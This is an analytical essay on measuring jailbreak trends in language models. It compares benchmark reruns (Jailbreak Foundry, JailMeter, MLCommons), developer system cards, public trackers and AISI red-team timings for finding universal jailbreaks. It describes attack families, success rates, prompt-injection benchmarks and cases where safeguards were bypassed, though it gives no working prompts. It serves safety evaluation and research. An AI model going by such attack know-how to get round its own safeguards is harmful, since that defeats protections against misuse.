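The published rates are also weak evidence of how vulnerable each year's current models were. For each paper, Jailbreak Foundry aimed to use the newest GPT model in the main results table. For the 18 attacks from 2025, that model was GPT-4o for twelve and the older GPT-4 for four. The most recent attack, EquaCode, dates from December 2025, more than a year and a half after GPT-4o came out.

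Researchers have good reasons to test new attacks on older models. They want to compare their attack with earlier ones, which have published results on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and a paper takes months to write. But a reader who sees an average success rate of 89 per cent for 2025 could easily assume that it measures 2025 attacks on 2025 models, when most of the results behind it are for 2025 attacks on models from 2023 and 2024.

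*Jailbreak Foundry* tests thirty attacks on ten models, and the results show how large the difference is. The table below gives results for the five models whose averages the paper reports in its text.

| Target | Year of release | Average over 30 attacks (%) | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2023 | 78.8 | No attack below 50%; several at 100% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 74.5 | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 2025 | 71.4 | One attack at 100% |
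| GPT-OSS-120B | August 2025 | 9.1 | 15 attacks at 0%; highest 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 29.5 | 6 attacks at 0%; highest 94% |

The OpenAI rows show a large improvement in resistance to a fixed set of attacks. The same thirty attacks achieved 74.5 per cent of goals on GPT-4o and 29.5 per cent on GPT-5.1, released about 18 months later. GPT-5.1 is much more capable than GPT-4o, so the drop is unlikely to be due to the lack of ability that made some small models look safe in JailMeter's tests.

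Part of the fall may have causes other than improved general safety. Most of the attacks' creators tested them on GPT-4 or GPT-4o and could adjust them until they worked, but few could have tested them on GPT-5.1. AdvBench's requests have also been public since 2023, so newer models may have learned to refuse those requests in particular. But many of the attacks disguise the request heavily, so memorising the original wording wouldn't stop them all.

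A model's age is a poor guide to its safety when the developers differ. Alibaba released Qwen3-14B in 2025, yet it is nearly as vulnerable as GPT-4o. Even within OpenAI, the open model GPT-OSS-120B resists most of the attacks better than GPT-5.1, which is a few months newer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models tested in July 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. A chart of attack success rates by release date could therefore rise or fall depending on which companies' models the researchers included.

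### Averages and the strongest attack

Between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-5.1, the average success rate fell by 49 percentage points, but the highest rate fell by only six, from 100 to 94 per cent. The contrast between average and highest is even sharper on GPT-OSS-120B, where an attacker who knew which of the thirty attacks worked best would achieve 82 per cent of goals, compared with an average of 9 per cent for one who picked at random. Trying other attacks as well on each request could raise the 82 per cent but not lower it.

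This supports Rando and colleagues' view that newer models are harder to attack on average but not much harder in the worst case. It may also help explain why developers can report real progress on a test suite while outsiders keep finding jailbreaks that work.

However, the highest rate in a set is a less stable measure than the average, because it depends on one attack and tends to rise as researchers add more. A set of three hundred attacks would probably contain a better one than a set of thirty, even against the same model. Comparing models by their worst result is fair here only because the same thirty attacks were run on all ten.

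The attacks that work best also differ between models. One variant of JAIL-CON, an attack from October 2025, succeeded on 94 per cent of goals on GPT-5.1 and 100 per cent on Qwen3-14B, but none on GPT-OSS-120B. EquaCode's success rate ranged from 2 per cent on GPT-OSS-120B to 100 per cent on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Jailbreak Foundry suggests that commercial assistants may be more vulnerable to requests written as code or structured documents because customers need them to handle such material well. Three of the thirty attacks use those forms, and they averaged 65.2 per cent on GPT-5.1 but 2.1 per cent on GPT-OSS-120B. The explanation is plausible, but two models and three attacks are too few to establish it.

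Some of the broader patterns rest on very few papers. The developers group attacks by how they search for a working prompt. On GPT-4, attacks that revise their prompts using the target's replies had an average success rate of 71.5 per cent, compared with 45.0 per cent for attacks that try many random variants. On GPT-5.1 the order was reversed, with 26.8 per cent for the first group and 50.9 per cent for the second. But two of the five attacks in the second group are JAIL-CON variants, which scored 94 and 90 per cent. The other three must have averaged about 23.5 per cent, slightly below the first group, so the reversal comes from one paper's method and not from random search in general.

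### Whether later attacks do better on one model

Jailbreak Foundry reran nine attacks on GPT-4 to check them against the original papers, using AdvBench requests for all nine. These runs provide its best evidence on attacks against a fixed target model.

| Attack | Date of paper | Reported on GPT-4 (%) | Rebuilt on GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Oct 2023 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| DeepInception | Nov 2023 | 41.6 | 42.0 |
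| ReNeLLM | Nov 2023 | 58.9 | 72.4 |
| WordGame | May 2024 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| WordGame+ | May 2024 | 91.9 | 93.0 |
| QueryAttack | Feb 2025 | 82.2 | 84.0 |
| SCP | Apr 2025 | 91.8 | 80.0 |
| AIM | Jun 2025 | 94.0 | 88.0 |
| JailExpert | Aug 2025 | 76.0 | 90.0 |

The three rebuilt attacks from 2023 averaged 59 per cent, and the six later ones averaged 88. Every later attack did better than every attack from 2023. If date made no difference, the three oldest of nine attacks would turn out to be the three weakest only once in 84 times. (The odds are a little less impressive than that because the two WordGame variants are so similar.)

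At least some of the later attacks' higher success seems to come from better methods rather than more searching. PAIR repeatedly revises its prompt in response to the target and is one of the most resource-intensive attacks in the collection. WordGame, a later attack, builds a single prompt without any such search, yet it achieved over 90 per cent of goals, compared with PAIR's 64 per cent.

The gap is probably somewhat too wide, because the comparison leaves out TAP, a strong attack from December 2023. Jailbreak Foundry checked its version of TAP on GPT-4o rather than GPT-4, and it achieved 86 per cent. If it had done equally well on GPT-4, the 2023 average would be 66 per cent instead of 59, still well below the later attacks.

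Attacks on GPT-4 show no sign of further improvement after May 2024. The two WordGame variants scored higher than all four attacks from 2025. On GPT-4o, the rebuilt attacks averaged 87 per cent for 2024 and 89 per cent for 2025, a difference too small to be meaningful. Both models were so vulnerable by then that attack success rates had little room to rise.

Success rates vary much more on GPT-5.1, but newer attacks are not always more successful. DeepInception and TAP, both from 2023, had a success rate of 0 per cent, while the two JAIL-CON variants of October 2025 achieved 90 per cent or more. But AIM, from June 2025, also scored 0 per cent, and AIR, from October 2024, achieved 78 per cent. On GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest attack was Mousetrap, from February 2025, with 82 per cent. EquaCode, the newest of the thirty, achieved 2 per cent. The developers chose these examples to show how much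 results vary, so they cannot be used to calculate an average by year. They show that some older attacks still work on newer models and that some new ones fail completely.

A fair test on a newer model would also have to separate the effect of an attack's age from that of the models its creators tested it on. A 2025 attack may do better on GPT-5.1 because its method is better, or because its creators tested it on more recent models that resemble GPT-5.1. The distinction may not matter to an attacker, but it affects whether the attack will still work on the next model.

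### Two other reruns

In JailMeter's rerun, success rates generally fell on newer models, which is consistent with Jailbreak Foundry's results for OpenAI models. Huang and colleagues found that the fall was clearest within a single family of models. They drew no conclusion about whether newer methods did better than older ones.

JailMeter's design makes newer models look safer than they would against a determined attacker. Huang and colleagues prepared one prompt for each combination of the 11 methods and 60 questions, using Llama 2 7B Chat or GPT-4o mini when a method needed a model to develop its prompts against. They then sent the same 660 prompts to every target. Methods such as PAIR adjust a prompt according to the target's replies, so a prompt adjusted to GPT-4o mini is less likely to work on other models. Jailbreak Foundry let such attacks adjust to each target separately. Its average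 success rate on GPT-5.1 was still only 26.8 per cent, which suggests that the fall in JailMeter's results isn't just an effect of reusing prompts.

The judge is another weak point. To save money, Huang and colleagues scored this experiment with a smaller model they had trained to imitate JailMeter, using answers from GPT-4o mini and Llama 2. It was 95 per cent accurate on their hand-labelled answers, all of which came from GPT-4o mini. Nobody has published its error rates on the newer targets. If it misses more successful attacks on them, the decline will look steeper than it is.

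Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) were less hopeful in *Robustness Over Time*, finding that a newer version of a model is often no more robust than the one it replaces. They prepared attacks with the help of other language models and tested them on successive versions. They later extended the study, which now covers 33 versions of OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models, up to Qwen 3.

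Jailbreaks are one of three kinds of attack in the study. In the misclassification tests, Liu and colleagues make small changes to a question or its instructions, such as replacing "happy" with "jovial" in a film review, and check whether the model still gives the correct label. In the hallucination tests, the model chooses between a correct answer and a plausible false one. A developer could train a model to refuse more harmful requests without improving its performance on either task.

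Of the three GPT-3.5 versions that Liu and colleagues tested, the November 2023 version did worst on misclassification and hallucination, although it resisted jailbreaks better. GPT-4 and GPT-4o became gradually more robust overall. So for OpenAI's models, the conflict with JailMeter largely disappears when only jailbreaks are compared.

Starting in late January 2024, Liu and colleagues also ran weekly misclassification tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to catch smaller updates within a version. They warn that such updates can worsen existing weaknesses.

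### Where the reruns disagree

The table sets out the main differences between the three studies.

| Study | Jailbreak methods | Prompts | Result for newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jailbreak Foundry* | 30, from 2023 to 2025 | Some methods adjust to each target | Much lower average on GPT-5.1, but strongest attack still at 94% |
| Huang and colleagues | 11 | The same prompts for every target | Generally lower |
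| Liu and colleagues | 3, all from 2023 | Prepared with other models | Better for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, often no better for Llama and Qwen |

The studies disagree most about Llama. Huang and colleagues found that jailbreaks succeeded less often on newer Llama and OpenAI models, while Liu and colleagues found that the Llama 3 models did much worse than earlier ones on all the study's tasks, including jailbreaks. In the hand-labelled test by Wan and colleagues, Llama 2 and Llama 3 were about equally vulnerable.

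Several design differences could explain this. Liu and colleagues tested base models, which haven't had the later training that teaches a model to refuse, as well as Meta's chat versions. They used three jailbreak methods and Huang and colleagues used 11, so a single method that works unusually well on Llama 3 would affect Liu and colleagues' results much more. The studies also used different judges, and in Wan and colleagues' test, changing the judge alone reversed the order of the two Llama models. None of the three studies varied these factors one at a time, so their results don't show which matters most.

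Studies also appear to conflict over whether published success rates can be trusted. In Jailbreak Foundry, most of the reproduced rates were close to the published ones. Huang and colleagues found that some methods did far worse than their creators had reported, especially methods that reword a request, split it into parts or revise it repeatedly. These changes can turn the request into a different, less harmful question, which the model then answers. A lenient judge counts that answer as a success, while JailMeter counts it as a failure.

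Both findings can be true. To check the rebuilt attacks, Jailbreak Foundry copied each paper's requests, target and definition of success as closely as possible, so a paper with a lenient judge would get its high score again. Huang and colleagues changed all three and reused prompts prepared on other models, so their lower rates don't come from the stricter judge alone. To separate the causes, someone would have to rescore the answers from Jailbreak Foundry's grid with a stricter judge. This would require no new attacks and would show how much of the rise on GPT-4 between 2023 and 2024 came from attacks that produced complete answers to the original requests.

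## Safety benchmarks repeated as new models are released

Some organisations run the same safety benchmark on each new model soon after its release. As long as the test doesn't change, the scores form a fixed-attack comparison, which shows only whether newer models resist those attacks better.

The comparison becomes less informative as the suite ages, because developers learn what it contains and train their models to refuse its prompts. One example is static obfuscation, which hides a request behind a code, a cipher or a fixed role-play template. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco made about 47,000 such attempts on each of two Claude models. Only 0.17 per cent succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.04 per cent against Fable 5. Both models would score almost perfectly on a benchmark made up of these attacks, but an automated search in the same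 study succeeded on 8.5 and 5.0 per cent of attempts respectively.

Old test sets also stop distinguishing between models. A Stanford database contains 81 models' answers to two well-known sets, the 400 requests in Mazeika and colleagues' HarmBench and the 995 prompts described in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* entry. It marks both sets as saturated. The database's HarmBench scores come from sending each request directly, without any of the original benchmark's attacks, so two "HarmBench" scores may measure quite different things.

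Replacing the old attacks with ones that still work makes the scores informative again, but the new scores are no longer comparable with the earlier ones. A new model can then score worse than its predecessor just because the test got harder. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and argue in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that developers should map what their tests can and can't measure. For a benchmark repeated over several years, that includes stating which score changes could come from the test itself.

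### Two versions of the MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium, released version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2025 and version 1.0 in 2026. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe a paired test. They send each system 264 harmful requests in plain form, then send the same requests again after rewriting them with published jailbreak techniques. The main measure, the resilience gap, is the difference between the two results:

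Resilience gap = unsafe responses under attack (%) − unsafe responses without an attack (%)

In version 1.0, the systems gave unsafe responses to 11.08 per cent of the plain requests and 18.65 per cent of those rewritten as jailbreaks, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. In version 0.5, about a year earlier, the gap was 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the fall as direct evidence of safer models, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between the two versions.

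The choice of models may explain much of the fall. Version 1.0 tested eight open models, and the three smaller ones had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the version 0.5 result. The overall average was 7.57, so the five larger models must have averaged about −0.5. MLCommons had aimed for five models of each size. If it had included two more small models with gaps similar to the other three, the overall gap would have been about ten points, even though no model's safety had changed.

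The panel also mixes models from different years, because MLCommons chose the most downloaded models, with at most one per developer in each size class. Qwen 2.5 7B, released in 2024, appears alongside much newer systems such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The Qwen model also helped to generate one of the attacks and was one of three models used to tune attack settings, so its gap may be too wide.

Three of the larger models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. The models may have detected the jailbreaks and refused, they may have failed to interpret the rewritten requests, or the judge may have misclassified disguised answers. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which explanation is right. But a negative gap doesn't mean that a model is hard to jailbreak. *Security Stress Test*, a report from FAR.AI, found that a jailbreak already shared on social media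 for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unmodified on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Changes to the requests matter because the gap is the rate of unsafe responses under attack minus the rate for plain requests. If a model's rate for plain requests falls from 10 per cent to 4 while its rate under attack stays at 18, the gap widens from 8 percentage points to 14, although the model has become safer. Worse answers to plain requests can likewise narrow the gap. For version 1.0, MLCommons kept only requests that had drawn unsafe responses from at least two of 12 systems in a screening test, which probably raised the rate without an attack and so reduced the largest possible gap.

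The results by type of harm show the same effect. Without an attack, the rate ranged from 1.56 per cent for violent crime to 20.31 per cent for sexual content. Under attack, the rates were nearly equal, at 16.67 per cent for violent crime and 17.67 per cent for sexual content. The gap was therefore 15.11 points for violent crime and −2.64 points for sexual content. These gaps differ mostly because models refuse plain requests about violent crime more reliably than plain requests for sexual content.

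A new judge can also change the gap. If a judge makes the same errors with and without an attack, its false alarms cancel out in the subtraction, but the gap still shrinks:

Measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

A judge that catches 90 per cent of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones would measure a true gap of 20 points as 16. One that catches 80 per cent and wrongly flags 30 per cent would measure it as 10.

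Maple and colleagues publish their judge's error rates, which few benchmarks do. On 859 hand-labelled answers, the judge missed 16.4 per cent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones. Those rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because a system that never gave an unsafe response would then score about 38 per cent, and the measured averages are only 11 and 19. The judge must wrongly flag far fewer of the benchmark's answers, perhaps because more of them are plain refusals. Readers therefore can't use the published rates to correct the benchmark's results or to work out how much of the fall from 19.8 to 7.57 came from the new judge.

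MLCommons guards against one cause of false progress by keeping the rewritten prompts and the list of attacks private, so developers can't easily train their models on them. However, it drew the underlying requests from a public practice set and plans to switch to a private one later. The switch should make future scores harder to game, but it will also be another break in the series.

### One developer's repeated test

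System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, sometimes contain longer series of results. Anthropic's are the most useful for studying attacks. VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures in early 2026 and found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave prompt-injection scores but didn't show how they changed with repeated attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute success rates.

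Anthropic's current prompt-injection benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, according to TechFeed, and covers coding, tool use and operating a computer. Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan and British and US government AI institutes. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 5.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives later figures of 2.8 per cent for Fable 5, 2.6 per cent for Mythos 5 and 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model yet on the benchmark.

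This is good evidence that Anthropic's newer models better resist a fixed set of injected instructions, but the differences between the latest models are small. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and their scores differ by 0.2 points, so the 0.6-point drop from Mythos 5 to Opus 5 is weak evidence of further improvement. The attacks also don't adapt to the model. When Anthropic used an attacker that did, at least one injection worked against Opus 5 in 13 of 40 coding scenarios.

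The series is short because Anthropic changed benchmarks in mid-2026. The Decoder reported a success rate of 33.6 per cent within ten attempts for Opus 4.5, but that figure came from the older benchmark, so it isn't comparable with Opus 4.8's 5.5 per cent.

### Three Claude models under the same attacks

In Franco's study, attacks succeeded most often against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models tested, which is a reason not to assume that each release is safer than the last. The overall rates combine results from two attacks that used the same 7,826 harmful requests. One searches for a working prompt by trying variations and building on the promising ones. The other rewrites each request once in a more persuasive form and doesn't adjust to the model's reply.

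| ASR of attempts (%) | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Both combined | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |

Fable 5.1 was less robust than Fable 5, mostly because persuasion attacks succeeded more often. Persuasion takes fewer resources than automated search, and was almost as effective against the newer model. Fable 5.1 did improve in some areas. Under automated search, the attack success rate for child-safety requests fell from 10.2 per cent to 5.5 per cent.

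Anthropic's own tests also gave mixed results. Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, resisted prompt injection better than any previous Anthropic model, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The trend a benchmark shows can therefore depend on whether it tests injected instructions or direct requests.

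The ranking of the oldest and newest models depends on the judging rule. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. If two had been enough, the success rate would have been slightly higher against Opus 4.8 (9.91 per cent) than against Fable 5.1 (9.75 per cent). Fable 5 was the most robust of the three under every rule.

A bigger doubt is that Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than he had against Fable 5. He argues that a better attacker should have helped both attacks about equally, whereas the success rate rose about 18-fold under persuasion and less than twofold under search. The newer attacker is therefore unlikely to explain the whole change, but the argument isn't conclusive, because the attacker model writes the persuasive prompts and the newer one may be better specifically at persuasive writing. Franco hasn't rerun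 the tests on Fable 5 with the newer attacker, which would settle the question.

Other companies' models also rank differently depending on the type of attack. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models in May 2026 and found that their order under single-message attacks differed from their order under attacks spread over longer conversations. It recommends that developers publish success rates for both types of attack with every release and manually review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points.

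### Two public trackers

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had reports on 78 models by early December 2026, based on 17 benchmarks. The company's researchers write the test items and keep them private so that the items don't end up in training data. The researchers collect new attacks through public contests, in which people try to break models whose names they don't know.

Two of the benchmarks test whether jailbreaks can get models to help with chemical or biological weapons. The table shows the chance that a single attempt succeeds against three models from November 2026.

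| Model | Date of report | Chemical (%) | Biological (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | 5.7 | 6.2 |

On the chemical benchmark, attacks succeeded four times as often against Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two models' reports are dated a day apart. FAR.AI found similarly uneven safeguards in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. A trend line through all 54 models on the chemical benchmark would therefore partly reflect which developers had released models most recently.

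The contests come closer to comparing attacks and models from the same period, because current attackers try their best ideas on current models. In the contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 per cent against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. But the models, goals and participants can change from one contest to the next, so a fall in the average rate wouldn't by itself show that defences are improving faster than attacks.

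Gray Swan also sells testing to the developers it ranks. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers them findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". The company publishes an independence policy, and nothing in the scores suggests favouritism. Keeping the test items private helps prevent developers from training on them, but it also makes errors harder for outsiders to find. Outsiders therefore have to trust the company more than they would with a public benchmark.

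The other tracker is the Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes comparisons of AI models and sells more detailed data to businesses. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the index on 1 December. It combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. One public test is FORTRESS, which Scale AI designed to measure safeguards against threats to national security and public safety. Gray Swan is among the many companies that supported the risk taxonomy published with the index, so the two trackers aren't entirely separate.

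The Safety Index averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on the refusals. Including harmless requests stops a model from getting a top score by refusing everything, but it also means that the index can rise while more harmful requests get through. For example, if refusals counted twice as much as harmless answers, a model that refused 96 per cent of harmful requests and answered 70 per cent of harmless ones would score 87.3. If its successor refused 93 per cent and answered 85 per cent, it would score 90.3, although the share of harmful requests it answered had risen from 4 per cent to 7. Anyone using the index to track how often attacks succeed needs the refusal rates from the adversarial test, not the combined score.

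Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' services but runs open models without safety filters, because an attacker with a copy of an open model can leave the filters out. This compares the risks realistically, but a new filter may improve a commercial model's score even if the model has not changed.

Filters can also hide a decline in a model's own refusals. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes a test of whether the model refuses requests for help in evading biological screening. With OpenAI's outer filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused, unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so a benchmark of the complete system would have shown no change. The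 test used harmful requests without a jailbreak, but the same problem affects any attack suite that tests only the model or only the whole system.

### How to link two attack suites

When an organisation changes its attack suite, it can continue its series of results by running both suites on at least one model. In this invented example, suite B replaces suite A, and the organisation has tested model M2 with both. The figures are ASRs of goals, in per cent.

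| Model | Suite A | Suite B | Linked to suite A |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (oldest) | 30 | – | 30 |
| M2 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| M3 (newest) | – | 40 | 16 |

Someone who compares M1's published score with M3's will see a rise from 30 to 40 per cent and conclude that attacks have become more successful. But M2's scores show that suite B is much harder to resist. The same model gave way on 20 per cent of goals under suite A and 50 per cent under suite B. To estimate how M3 would have done on suite A, multiply its score on suite B by the ratio of M2's two scores:

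M3 on suite A ≈ 40 × (20 ÷ 50) = 16

The linked series falls from 30 to 16 per cent. This assumes that changing suites multiplies every model's success rate by the same factor, here 2.5.

Proportionality can't hold exactly at high rates, because a model that scored 60 per cent on suite A would have to score 150 per cent on suite B. One alternative is to link the odds of success (successes divided by failures). M3's odds on suite B are two-thirds of M2's (40 to 60 against 50 to 50), so its odds on suite A should also be two-thirds of M2's, which gives a success rate of 14.3 per cent instead of 16. The Stanford database uses a method of this kind, called a Rasch model, to put the HarmBench results of 80 of its 81 models on one scale. The method can't place the remaining model because its answers all received the same score, which sets no limit on how far along the scale it might be.

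A linked score is also less certain than a directly measured one, because it depends on three rates, each with its own sampling error. With 100 independent goals in each test, M3's linked score of 16 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 10 to 26. The interval would be far wider if M2 had scored 1 or 2 per cent on the old suite, as often happens when a suite is due for replacement.

A larger sample wouldn't fix a biased link. Organisations often build a new suite from attacks that work on the latest model, which in this example is M2. That may raise M2's score on suite B more than M3's. If M2 would have scored 40 per cent on an equally difficult suite built without reference to it, M3's score of 40 would show no improvement, and its linked score would be 20. Training can also bias the link. If M2's developer had trained it on suite A, and it would have scored 28 per cent there without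 that training, M3's linked score should be 22.4.

Linked estimates are least accurate when some attacks work only on some models, as in Jailbreak Foundry's tests. Franco's results show how large the error can be. If he had used automated search up to Fable 5 and then switched to persuasion, with Fable 5 the only model tested both ways, the linked estimate for Fable 5.1 under search would be 7.63 × (5.02 ÷ 0.42), or about 91 per cent. The measured rate was 8.75 per cent. Linking the odds instead of the rates gives about 51 per cent, still far too high. Fable 5 was a poor model to link through because it was unusually resistant to persuasion.

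Testing several models on both suites would reveal such a problem. If attacks succeed 2.5 times as often on suite B as on suite A for one model, but 18 times as often for another, no single factor can convert results between the suites. If the factors are similar across models from different developers, the link is more believable.

MLCommons already uses a related idea in its grades, which are based on a system's rate of unsafe responses relative to that of a reference system. But the reference for version 1.0 came from the smaller models in its panel. If a later version uses a different reference, grades could change even if the systems don't. A system that gives unsafe responses 12 per cent of the time would be graded "Good" against a reference of 10 per cent but "Fair" against a reference of 6 per cent. Keeping the same reference system for several versions would avoid this. An open model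 is the safer choice because nobody can withdraw or update every copy. With a commercial model, the organisation has to run both suites before the developer changes or retires the model.

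## Time, money and attempts needed to break deployed systems

A benchmark measures how often a chosen set of attacks works, but real attackers can keep trying new ones until they succeed or give up. Red teams, which imitate attackers to find weaknesses, use current methods on current systems, so their results come close to comparing attacks and defenses from the same period. They nearly always succeed, so the time, money and attempts each success takes are more informative than the success rate. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the forbidden information they drew out was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given.

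### What a delay is worth

Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model. Of these, 900 would give up after an hour of trying to break it, 90 would give up after ten hours and ten would never give up. A model that takes ten minutes to break would stop none of them, while one that takes seven hours would stop 900. A red team with enough time would record a success against both.

Longer attacks also give the developer more chances to notice them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company may review, restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help. AISI adds that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay when a dangerous use becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and others time to prepare.

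Somebody only has to find a universal jailbreak once. If the finder publishes it, the next attacker may need only minutes, however long the search took. The developer of a commercial system can then block it, but the developer of an open model can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. A full measure of effort would therefore include both how long a jailbreak takes to find and how long it keeps working, but published figures mostly cover the search.

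### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Expert testers looked for a universal jailbreak that would make each system answer requests about biological misuse. This took ten minutes on the earlier system, because a publicly known vulnerability still worked, and over seven hours on the later one, because they had to develop a new jailbreak. The two jailbreaks performed about equally well, and AISI puts the difference in effort at roughly 40-fold.

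AISI also ran the two tests six months apart, so the attackers had time to improve too. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, says his team builds more sophisticated attacks every time developers improve their defences. If the testers did get better in those six months, an unchanged team would have found an even wider gap. In this one comparison, the defence improved faster than a skilled team's attacks.

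The size of the improvement is much less certain than its direction, because one time is for applying a known attack and the other includes inventing a new one. If the first developer had blocked that single public vulnerability, the testers might have needed hours on its system too.

Luck could also explain some of the gap. As a rough model, suppose that testers working on a system find jailbreaks at random moments, at a steady average rate. If two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that one search takes at least *k* times as long as the other is:

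2 ÷ (*k* + 1)

Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes, and about one pair of equally secure systems in 21 would show a gap this large by chance. AISI also presents the pair as an example, and a striking gap is more likely to turn up when there are several pairs to choose from. The need for a new jailbreak is stronger evidence than the ratio, because it doesn't depend on how quickly the testers had a good idea.

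AISI doesn't name the two systems or say whether the same developer made them, and some developers' models take much longer to break than others'. Davies says his team needs about 30 minutes to break some providers' latest models and about five hours for others. Comparing an older model from a careless developer with a newer one from a careful developer could therefore produce a tenfold gap even if neither developer's safeguards had changed over time.

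The choice of biological misuse matters even more. Companies have put unusual effort into defending against it, and harmless requests are rarer in this area than in many others, so a strict filter blocks fewer legitimate users. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. AISI also found that some malicious requests needed no jailbreak. It warns that progress can look rapid or very slight depending on which systems and requests a tester chooses.

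Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. Computer Weekly overstated the evidence when it reported that the time had risen "across multiple model generations", because there were only two measurements.

### Later tests by the institute

AISI doesn't appear to have repeated the comparison. A list of its red team's posts up to 23 November 2026 covers sabotage, cheating and ways to attack monitoring systems, but none of the titles suggests a new timed test of two generations. Later timings come from other publications and are for other kinds of request.

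*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the lab's team took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips. Two months later, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 described several rounds of testing in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI then fixed them. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

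The table sets these times beside the earlier ones and FAR.AI's test of a DeepSeek model.

| Reported | Target | Type of request | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Earlier of AISI's pair | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | Later of AISI's pair | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| December 2025 | One model, timed by Davies's team | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
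| December 2025 | The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's newest chatbot | Hacking | About 6 hours |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism | 15 minutes |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyberattacks | Often within hours |

The seven hours of 2025 and the six hours of 2026 don't show that progress stopped, because the first figure is for biology and the second is for hacking, which seems harder to guard against. On deliberately difficult test cases, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous biological material and 80.6 per cent of the dangerous cyber material. Davies gives no separate time for hacking in 2025, so the figures can't show whether defences against it improved. If hacking requests took minutes that year, as other harmful requests did on the model he described, six hours would be a big improvement.

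The testers also had access that an ordinary attacker lacks, and without it breaking the system would probably take much longer. In an earlier project on biological misuse, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, its internal policy and the written reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off some protections so that testers could examine others separately. For GPT-5.6, AISI again saw the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and learned immediately whether a filter had flagged an attempt. This access helps testers find faults, but if it grows from one year to the next, the time they need to break a system can fall even as its defences improve.

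Some of the work is also automated. The Star reports that the team used a custom program to send thousands of prompts to one system, which eventually gave instructions for making a lethal mixture. A count of expert hours may leave out most of such a search. OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 GPU-hours. The best jailbreak it found let an attacker complete 10.0 per cent of a set of hacking tasks under the safeguards of the time, and none after OpenAI adjusted them. The later result covers only that one jailbreak, which OpenAI had already studied, and AISI's experts kept finding others within hours.

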